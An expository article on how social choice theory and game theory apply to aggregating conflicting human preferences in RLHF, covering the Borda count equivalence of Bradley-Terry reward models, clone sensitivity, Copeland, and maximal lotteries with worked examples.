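# Game-theoretic and social-choice methods for aggregating human preferences in AI alignment

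## Pairwise comparisons, disagreement and the standard way of training on them

Preference aggregation in AI alignment is the task of combining many people's conflicting judgements into one standard of behaviour for a language model. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then on people's opinions of its answers. Those people often disagree, so any procedure that turns their opinions into a single model contains a rule for settling disagreements, whether or not anyone chose it. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, have examined many such rules and their faults since the 1950s. Game theory is relevant because one of these rules, the maximal lottery, is the solution of a two-player game.

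### How developers collect comparisons

People find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes answers good, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. So developers ask annotators to compare answers. An annotator reads a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and two candidate responses, and picks the one they prefer.

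*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and showed them between 4 and 9 responses to the same prompt. Each contractor ranked the responses, and the researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for 4 responses and 36 for 9. The comparison data covered about 33,000 training prompts. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons.

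These contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, so the data still contain a good deal of conflict. Later figures are similar, though somewhat higher. In *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also declare a tie, agreement approached 80% on a sample of 300 prompts.

### Win rates, utilities and the Bradley-Terry model

Fix one prompt and two responses x and y to it. The win rate P(x beats y) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers x to y. The margin is the difference between the two win rates:

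M(x, y) = P(x beats y) − P(y beats x)

If 65 people in 100 prefer x to y, the win rate of x is 0.65 and the margin is 0.30. A margin of 1 means that everybody prefers x, and a margin of −1 means that everybody prefers y. Neither the win rate nor the margin measures how strongly people hold their preferences.

For that, theorists assign each person a utility u(x), a number for how good response x is for that person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model then links utilities to choices. It is the assumption that a person picks x over y with probability

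σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When the two responses have equal utility, each is chosen half the time. As the gap widens, people choose the better response more often, and a larger β makes that probability rise faster. With β = 1, they choose it only 73% of the time even at the widest possible gap, from 0 to 1. With β = 5, they choose it more than 99% of the time at that gap, and 73% of the time at a gap of 0.2. The model assumes randomness because real comparison data never fit one utility function exactly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe it as the common way to allow for people who are noisy or inconsistent.

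In a population, each person has their own utilities, and the win rate of x over y is the average of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) across everyone. Gölz and colleagues study this version.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. It starts from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training. A "policy" is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

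The first step fits a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number r. Developers adjust it until the numbers explain the comparisons as well as possible under a Bradley-Terry model with r in place of u. In practice they minimise the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

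summed over all comparisons in the dataset. A comparison adds little to the loss when the winner already scores far above the loser, and a lot when the order is wrong. No β appears, since the fit can stretch or shrink the scale of r to the same effect. Only differences in reward matter, too: adding a constant to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged. With just two responses and a win rate of 0.65, an unrestricted fit to plentiful data settles on a reward gap of log(0.65/0.35), about 0.62.

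The second step trains the policy π to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy. For a given prompt it maximises

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide. If the reference policy chooses evenly among three responses and the new policy always gives the same one, it is log 3, or about 1.1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text like that on which developers fitted it, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. (They write β for λ, which is a different quantity from the β of the Bradley-Terry model.)

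This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

The trained policy shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards high-reward responses, and a smaller λ shifts them further. If the reference policy gives each of the two earlier responses, with their reward gap of 0.62, half the time, then with λ = 1 the trained policy gives the favoured response 65% of the time, exactly its win rate. With λ = 0.1 it gives that response 99.8% of the time. The same reward model and data can therefore turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-certainty in the policy when λ is small.

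Theorists often replace the penalty with a constraint and maximise the reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some radius τ. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal for some penalty strength λ is also optimal under the constraint when τ equals that policy's own divergence. They also prove the converse, that every policy that is optimal under the constraint is optimal under the penalty for some λ.

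Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as λ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the loss from the first step and no separate reward model. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, this produces the same policy as RLHF.

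### Noise and disagreement

A win rate of 0.65 for A over B can come from noise or from disagreement. With noise, everybody has the same utilities and mildly prefers A, but each person picks A only 65% of the time because people are careless or the difference is hard to see. With disagreement, people have different utilities, and 65% of them always pick A while 35% always pick B.

The reward model is the same in both cases, with a gap of 0.62 in favour of A. This is right for the first population, where A is better for everyone. In the second, a policy that always answers A gives more than a third of the people their worse option every time, and whether A is even better on average depends on how strongly each group prefers its option. By fitting one reward function, RLHF treats disagreement as if it were noise. Halpern and colleagues describe this as assuming that annotators are interchangeable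 and that their conflicts are errors around a common truth. Gölz and colleagues speak of a "mythical" user whose utilities best explain everybody's comparisons but who need not resemble any actual person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for both cases. It means anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or a momentary lapse of attention. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot for college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who depend on it.

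Agreement rates between people cannot show how much of the conflict in real data is noise, because noise and differences in values both lower them. Asking the same person twice measures noise more directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where the first answer had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". A rough calculation that ignores the option of calling the responses about the same gives 68% if people pick their favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion. Two people with identical utilities and that much noise would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is tiny and the task was different from OpenAI's, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 73% for InstructGPT. Still, it suggests that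 conflicting labels can result from noise as well as from a clash of values.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons were in the training data, so the groups did not differ much. But OpenAI had picked these contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which would have removed some disagreement before the data was collected. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that following the average labeller may be wrong where a text affects a minority more than others.

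### A majority cycle

A small example shows what disagreement can do when there is no noise at all. Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt, and a population in which every person has a firm ranking and always chooses by it:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 65 to 35. The first and second groups prefer B to C, which makes 75 to 25. But the second and third prefer C to A, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The full set of win rates, with each row's response against each column's, is:

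| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | – | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | – |

The margins are M(A, B) = 0.30, M(B, C) = 0.50 and M(C, A) = 0.20. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although no individual's preferences form a cycle.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a majority comparison. There is none here, since A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. Whichever response a model gives, a majority would have preferred another one.

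No reward function can reproduce this table, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley-Terry model gives a way to measure the conflict. Under a single reward function, the log-odds of the three comparisons are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which must add up to zero. In the example they are 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41, and add up to 2.12. Bradley-Terry noise around one shared set of utilities could not have produced the table either, however large the noise, because it never reverses the order of two responses in the exact win rates. With enough data, a cycle is therefore a sign of something other than this kind of noise. Developers who fit a reward model to the table anyway will get a ranking that contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

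### Which rule?

Turning such a table into a policy requires a rule for combining preferences, and voting theory does not identify a single best one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a dictatorship is the only rule that can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and judging each pair of options solely by how people rank that pair. Every practical rule violates at least one of these conditions, usually the last, and the rules differ in what they replace it with.

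Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show that three voting rules can pick three different winners from the same rankings. Their example has 23 voters whose rankings of three options form a cycle, like the one above. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which in this case drops the narrowest majority, elects B.

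Their position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and was one of a burst of papers linking voting theory to RLHF in early 2024. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) counts nine such papers, three of them position papers, that appeared while it was in preparation. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. One of their proposals keeps most of the standard method but has a jury, instead of one annotator, rank the responses to each prompt. Developers would merge the rankings with a voting rule they have chosen openly and train the reward model on the result, so that disagreements between annotators are no longer settled implicitly when the reward model is fitted.

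Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious about applying social choice results to RLHF. Elections have a small, fixed set of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees a handful, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore split the problem into generalising from the comparisons to new responses and aggregating the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that research on RLHF had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation, which is reasonable only if annotators do not disagree in ways that matter.

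Gölz and colleagues study the neglected half and set the other aside. They fix one prompt and a finite list of responses, and in their main results they let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the observed win rates converge to their true values. The rule's input is then a table of win rates like the one for A, B and C.

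## How a single reward model settles disagreement: the Borda count

With unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses such as A, B and C in the same order as the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses in the data.

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the running example, A earns two points from 40% of people and one from another 25%, or 1.05 points per person. Dividing by two, the number of opponents, gives 0.525, which is also the average of A's win rates, 0.65 and 0.40. The two calculations always agree because a candidate's points on a ballot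 equal the number of opponents ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only rule assigning points by rank that can be computed from win rates alone, while the others need the full rankings.

### Why the fit ranks by average win rate

Let D be the distribution from which developers draw the two responses in each comparison. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y beats z) over opponents z drawn from D, where a response counts as tied with itself. With unlimited data, the loss from the first step of RLHF becomes

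L(r) = − E[P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

averaged over independent draws of y and z.

Take a single pair and raise r(y) slightly. The pair's contribution to the loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences must average to zero over y's opponents, so

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y beats z)] = Borda(y).

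The best fit therefore gets every response's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual pairs badly wrong.

The function f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))] is the same for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. Since f(r(y)) = Borda(y), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The loss may have no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. A small penalty on squared rewards solves this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the condition then becomes f(r(y)) + c · r(y) = Borda(y), where c depends on the strength of the penalty. The left side still rises with r(y), so the rewards still rank responses by Borda count.

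Halpern and colleagues trace one part of this argument, the equation for average win rates, to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that a single set of strengths had generated the results. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it in 2023 to RLHF with people whose preferences differ.

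They also tested this on a toy problem in which responses are numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number for half the people and zero for the other half. Average utility rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda score drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the people like the responses from that point on least. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

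A second experiment used a language model, Llama-2-7B, and Anthropic's published comparisons. Some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the team relabelled half the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt did not reveal which standard applied. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses, each containing a safe answer and a harmful one elicited by a jailbreak prompt. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. That the combined model fell between the other two is consistent with the Borda count, but also with many other ways of averaging conflicting labels.

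### B wins the running example

| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward, relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.425 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 65% of people prefer A to B. It implies that 52% prefer B to A, when the true figure is 35%, and that 58% prefer B to C, when the true figure is 75%. The implied rates average 55%, as the true rates do, which the proof requires. If the reference policy chooses evenly among the three responses, training with λ = 0.1 gives a policy that answers B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%.

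The Borda count can go against a majority even when there is a Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's favourite and beats both other colours head to head, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

This is not obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks red last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. In the running example, B is the last choice of the fewest people (25%, against 35% for A and 40% for C). Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is a reasonable aim for a model that must give everyone the same answer. Borda also never puts a response first if it loses to every other one, because such a response scores below one half and the average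 score is one half. If every person has a consistent ranking and prefers x to y, x scores higher than y.

The usual complaint is that such a rule favors bland answers, since an answer that many people love and many others hate will score worse than one that nobody minds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. This is plausible, but the theorem cannot establish it for any particular chatbot.

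The Borda count uses the order in which each person ranks responses and ignores how strongly they prefer one to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people choose without noise, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. A person's last-ranked response therefore counts the same whether it is disastrous or merely the worst of a good set. As a result, the response with the highest Borda score can have lower average utility than another. They also prove that ranking by Borda score matches ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution.

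Borda also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose that a quarter of the people who rank A, B, C (10% of the population) say they prefer C to B and report their other preferences truthfully. B's win rate over C falls from 75% to 65%, its Borda score drops to 0.50, and their favourite, A, wins with 0.525.

### The result depends on who the opponents are

The scores above assume that each response meets the other two equally often. In practice a language model writes the responses, and it produces some of them far more often than others. Here are the Borda scores in the running example when one response makes up 70% of the draws and the other two 15% each:

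| Most common response | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 | C |
| B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 | A |
| C | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | B |

Each response wins once, even though no one's preferences change. The winner is always the response that beats the most common response. When the reference policy supplies the responses, it therefore affects the outcome in two ways, as the starting point of training and as the source of the responses that others are compared against.

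Adding a copy of a response can have the same effect. If an exact copy of B joins the original three responses, and each response is compared with the other three equally often, A is compared with B twice and scores (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3 = 0.567. B ties with its copy and scores (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75)/3 = 0.533. A now wins instead of B, even though the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences. Voting theorists call immunity to this problem independence of clones. The Borda count lacks this property, while maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies.

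Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, which recur with different wording, order or length. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see depends on sampling and filtering, and is weak evidence of what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same reward, and all the earlier rewards should stay almost unchanged. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property, and they add weights to fix it. They represent each response as a point in space, using an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text). The weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to y than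 to any other response in the data. Each comparison between y and z then counts w(y) · w(z) times in the loss, so responses in a crowded region count for less. If B and its copy split B's original third of the space, the weighted scores are 0.533 for B and 0.517 for A, so B again ranks above A.

The proof assumes that people's utilities change smoothly across the space. In a small demonstration, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward, but art came first after they added near-copies to the data. The weighted fit hardly changed. They built this case to show the problem, and they note that real answers to such a prompt may not divide so neatly. The demonstration therefore does not show how often near-copies change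 a reward model in practice.

The remedy also depends on the choice of embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. Two answers that differ by a single "not" may lie close together in an embedding even though people feel very differently about them. A bizarre answer gets a large weight because no other answer is near it. Developers still have to decide which differences between answers matter, even though they no longer have to find duplicates.

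### Majority labels give a different rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Every pairwise win rate then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests and so always comes first, as blue does in the colour example.

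The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. In the running example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. Adding a copy of a response can still change the result. With a second B in the data, A wins two of its three contests and gets the highest reward.

The difference between the two kinds of label may explain why papers disagree about which rule RLHF follows. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward modelling to computing Copeland winners. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result of Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities, and selects a Condorcet winner, when a single evaluator labels each comparison. A single label is a one or a zero, like a majority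 vote, but it need not match the majority's choice. If a random person labelled each of the three pairs in the running example, all three labels would agree with the majorities only 29% of the time. A reward model also generalises between similar responses, which in effect pools their labels and recovers the vote proportions. Borda therefore seems to better describe a model trained on many single labels from people who disagree, and Copeland one trained on majority votes.

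### When responses share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so changing them to fit one comparison also changes the scores of other responses. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the simplest such case, where each response has a fixed list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They proved that the best linear fit can rank y above x even when everyone prefers x to y. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of others.

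Their counterexample has two features, which can be thought of as an answer's length and friendliness. Suppose 60% of people judge an answer by length plus friendliness, and 40% prefer shorter answers. Three answers have length and friendliness (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, and a linear reward can match that spacing only by rewarding length and ignoring friendliness.

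Now we add a near-copy of each answer. The copies repeat the original comparisons, so the fitted reward model barely changes. We place the copy of (0, 0) at (−0.01, 0.02), which makes it slightly shorter and slightly friendlier. Everybody prefers this copy to the original, the majority because the gain in friendliness outweighs the loss in length, and the minority because it is shorter. But the reward model rewards almost nothing except length, so it ranks the copy lower.

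In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain what goes wrong. When people disagree about a pair, the loss grows if the two scores are far apart in either direction, which limits the size of the parameters. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses has very little.

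The problem persists with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and suitable bounds on their parameters. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and transformers. In these proofs, they fix the model first and then construct responses that make it fail. Larger models need larger constructions, and a polynomial of degree 10 takes 112 carefully placed responses. The proofs establish that no fixed model of these kinds respects unanimity on all data, which is much weaker than showing that reward models in use often violate it.

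Unanimity is also rare among large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is worse than another on all three should not receive a higher reward.

Ge and colleagues change the aggregation rule. They adapt Copeland to linear rewards so that it always respects unanimous preferences, and their version requires only the unanimous preferences and the majority's choice in each pair. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. They represent each comparison as the vector difference between the two responses' features. If these vectors all have the same length and their directions cover the space uniformly, the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that are not in the data. Uniform directions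 do not guarantee this if the lengths vary.

Even with such data, the fit can contradict majorities that a linear reward could satisfy. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. When two groups want different things, a reward that follows every majority must switch entirely from one group's direction to the other's as a group's share passes 50%, and developers may prefer a compromise. The guarantee for unanimous preferences is also difficult to obtain in practice. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly.

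## Maximal lotteries: choosing at random by solving a game

In the running example, every response loses a majority vote to some other response, including B, the reward model's first choice. A maximal lottery avoids these defeats by choosing among responses at random, with probabilities such that no other distribution, and so no single response, beats it on average in pairwise comparison. Solving a small game gives these probabilities.

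### The margin game

Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first M(x, y), the margin of x over y. When the margin is negative, the money goes the other way. In the running example, with the first player's response in the rows and the second's in the columns, the first player receives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
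| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and swapping their choices reverses the payment.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always names the same response is easy to exploit. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution p from which the player draws a response each time. If the first player uses p and the second uses q, the expected payment is

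M(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y),

summed over all pairs of responses. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, convert this into a win rate. If each player draws a response, a random person prefers the first player's with probability 1/2 + M(p, q)/2, where two identical responses count as half a win each.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The maximal lotteries are exactly the equilibrium strategies of the margin game. Playing one guarantees an expected payment of at least zero, which is a win rate of at least 50%, whatever the opponent does.

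### Why an unbeaten lottery always exists

Suppose the first player has to announce p before the second player chooses. The second can simply copy it. Two players with the same strategy have an expected payment of zero, since M(x, y) and M(y, x) cancel out and occur equally often. The player who announces first therefore cannot guarantee more than zero. If the second player has to announce q instead, the first can copy that and receive at least zero. In symbols,

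max_p min_q M(p, q) ≤ 0 ≤ min_q max_p M(p, q).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two outer quantities are equal in any finite zero-sum game, provided that players may use mixed strategies. Both must then be zero in this game, and their common amount is called the value of the game. A strategy p that achieves the maximum on the left never has a negative expected payment, so it is a maximal lottery.

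A Condorcet winner gives the same guarantee with a single response, but it does not always exist. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) therefore describe maximal lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners" in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*.

### Solving the running example

The payment against a mixed strategy is an average of the payments against single responses, so it is enough to check the single responses. A maximal lottery is any p that satisfies

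p(x) ≥ 0 for every x, Σ p(x) = 1, and Σ_x p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y.

These conditions are all linear, so we can find a solution with a linear program that replaces the last zero with a variable v and maximizes v. The maximum is zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that this takes time polynomial in the size of the table. That time is negligible for a handful of responses, but nobody can write down the table for every answer a language model might give.

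In the example, the last condition gives three inequalities:

- against A: 0.20 · p(C) ≥ 0.30 · p(B)
- against B: 0.30 · p(A) ≥ 0.50 · p(C)
- against C: 0.50 · p(B) ≥ 0.20 · p(A)

Combining them gives p(C) ≥ 1.5 · p(B) ≥ 0.6 · p(A) ≥ p(C). The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality must be an equality. Hence p(B) is 0.4 times p(A), p(C) is 0.6 times p(A), and the only solution is **A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3**. The expected margins are

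- against A: 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0

The lottery only ties with each response, but its advantage is that it wins 50% of comparisons even in the worst case. The policy that the reward model produced at λ = 0.1, which gives B 65% of the time, wins only about 40% of comparisons against a model that always answers A.

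In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities don't measure popularity. B has the highest Borda score but the smallest probability, while C has the lowest score and gets 0.3. C must be included in the lottery because it is the only response that beats A.

This lottery is unique, as is usual. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton that there is exactly one maximal lottery whenever an odd number of people have strict rankings. Exact ties can produce several maximal lotteries. For example, if two responses split the population 50 to 50, every mixture of them is maximal.

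### Winners, dominated responses and copies

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. A lottery that gives any probability to another response has a negative expected margin against the winner, so it is not maximal. In the earlier example of three colours, where Borda chose red, the maximal lottery always chooses blue, the majority's favourite.

A maximal lottery gives zero probability to a response y if everyone prefers some other response x to it. Anyone who ranks y above a third response also ranks x above that response, so x does at least as well as y against every other response, and it also beats y. If y had positive probability in a maximal lottery, y would tie with that lottery, so x would beat it, which contradicts the definition of a maximal lottery.

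Adding an exact copy of an option does not distort the result either. If we add a copy of B to the running example, the table gains a second row and column identical to B's, and the entry comparing B with its copy is zero. The three inequalities then depend only on the total probability of B and its copy, so A keeps 0.5, C keeps 0.3, and B and its copy share 0.2 in any proportion. Under Borda, adding the same copy changed the winner from B to A.

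Now suppose the two versions of B differ slightly and people prefer one or the other, but everyone still ranks them next to each other. A and C keep their shares, and the version the majority prefers gets the whole 0.2.

### The conditions that single out maximal lotteries

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that two consistency conditions together leave only this rule:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together choose it as well.
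- **Composition-consistency:** if everyone ranks certain responses next to each other, as with versions of one answer, their number does not affect the probabilities of the other responses. The versions divide their joint share as the rule would if they were the only options.

Maximal lotteries satisfy the first condition because the margins of a merged population are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. So if no response beats a lottery in either group, none beats it in the merged population.

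The theorem covers rules that turn people's strict rankings of any finite set of responses, drawn from an infinite pool, into one or more lotteries. The rule may depend only on the share of people with each ranking. It must also be continuous, return every mixture of any two lotteries it returns, and follow a unanimous preference between two responses. It must be decisive too, so that whenever it returns several lotteries, an arbitrarily small change in the shares can reduce them to one. Under these conditions, a rule is population-consistent and composition-consistent if and only if it returns exactly the maximal lotteries.

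Other rules fail one of the two main conditions. Borda satisfies population-consistency but is sensitive to copies. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and adopts their first choice, is population-consistent and unaffected by the number of copies, but it does not divide probability between the versions as composition-consistency requires. No decisive rule that returns only a set of winning responses, without assigning them probabilities, can satisfy both conditions. Brandl and colleagues present their result as one way to settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, the central property of Borda's method, and also select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

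Brandl and Brandt restate the theorem for finite numbers of voters and show why several of the background conditions are necessary. A rule that accepts every possible lottery would qualify if decisiveness were not required, and a rule that first reverses everyone's ranking would qualify without the condition on unanimous preferences. The infinite pool also matters in their version, because some other rules satisfy both conditions when the pool is finite, although any lottery those rules return is still approximately maximal.

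The theorem is a strong argument for maximal lotteries if one accepts both conditions. Population-consistency is attractive for training data because developers often pool comparisons from several groups of annotators, but it applies only when the groups would choose exactly the same lottery.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) cites a proof that the conditions in Arrow's theorem become compatible if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, and that the resulting rule is maximal lotteries. This assumption ignores the strength of preferences, just as the win rates do, because a slightly better outcome counts as much as a vastly better one.

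### Size of the majority, or only who wins

One variant of the rule replaces every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1. In the running example, this makes the game identical to rock-paper-scissors, so the solution gives each response a probability of one third. That lottery wins only 47% of comparisons against B, because the variant treats B's 75 to 25 win over C the same as C's 60 to 40 win over A. The variant needs less information, since it uses only the majority's choice in each pair.

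The variant is not population-consistent. Suppose a second group, the same size as the first, splits into three equal camps that rank the responses C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Its majorities form the opposite cycle, each with a margin of one third, so the variant again gives each response a probability of one third. But when the two groups merge, B narrowly beats both A and C and takes all the probability. With full margins, the two groups choose different lotteries, so population-consistency does not apply.

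The variant came first, in a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras. Peter Fishburn arrived at the idea independently and studied it in more detail in 1984, allowing margins of any size to count, along with other ways of weighting majorities. In 1993 Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied the set of responses that get positive probability in the variant and called it the bipartisan set. Some later authors, including Khalaf and colleagues, use that name for the full-margin version too.

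Political scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists have also rediscovered the rule. In machine learning it appears in work on dueling bandits, where an algorithm chooses which options to compare and learns only which one won. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out that the "von Neumann winner" of that literature is the maximal lottery, in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes the rule as a target for language models and connects it to Nash learning from human feedback, in which the players are language models.

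### Random answers

The most obvious objection is that the outcome depends on chance. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who discussed the method for political elections in 1992, thought nothing could be fairer than such a lottery but doubted whether the public would accept it. Brandl and colleagues agree that choosing a president this way would be highly controversial.

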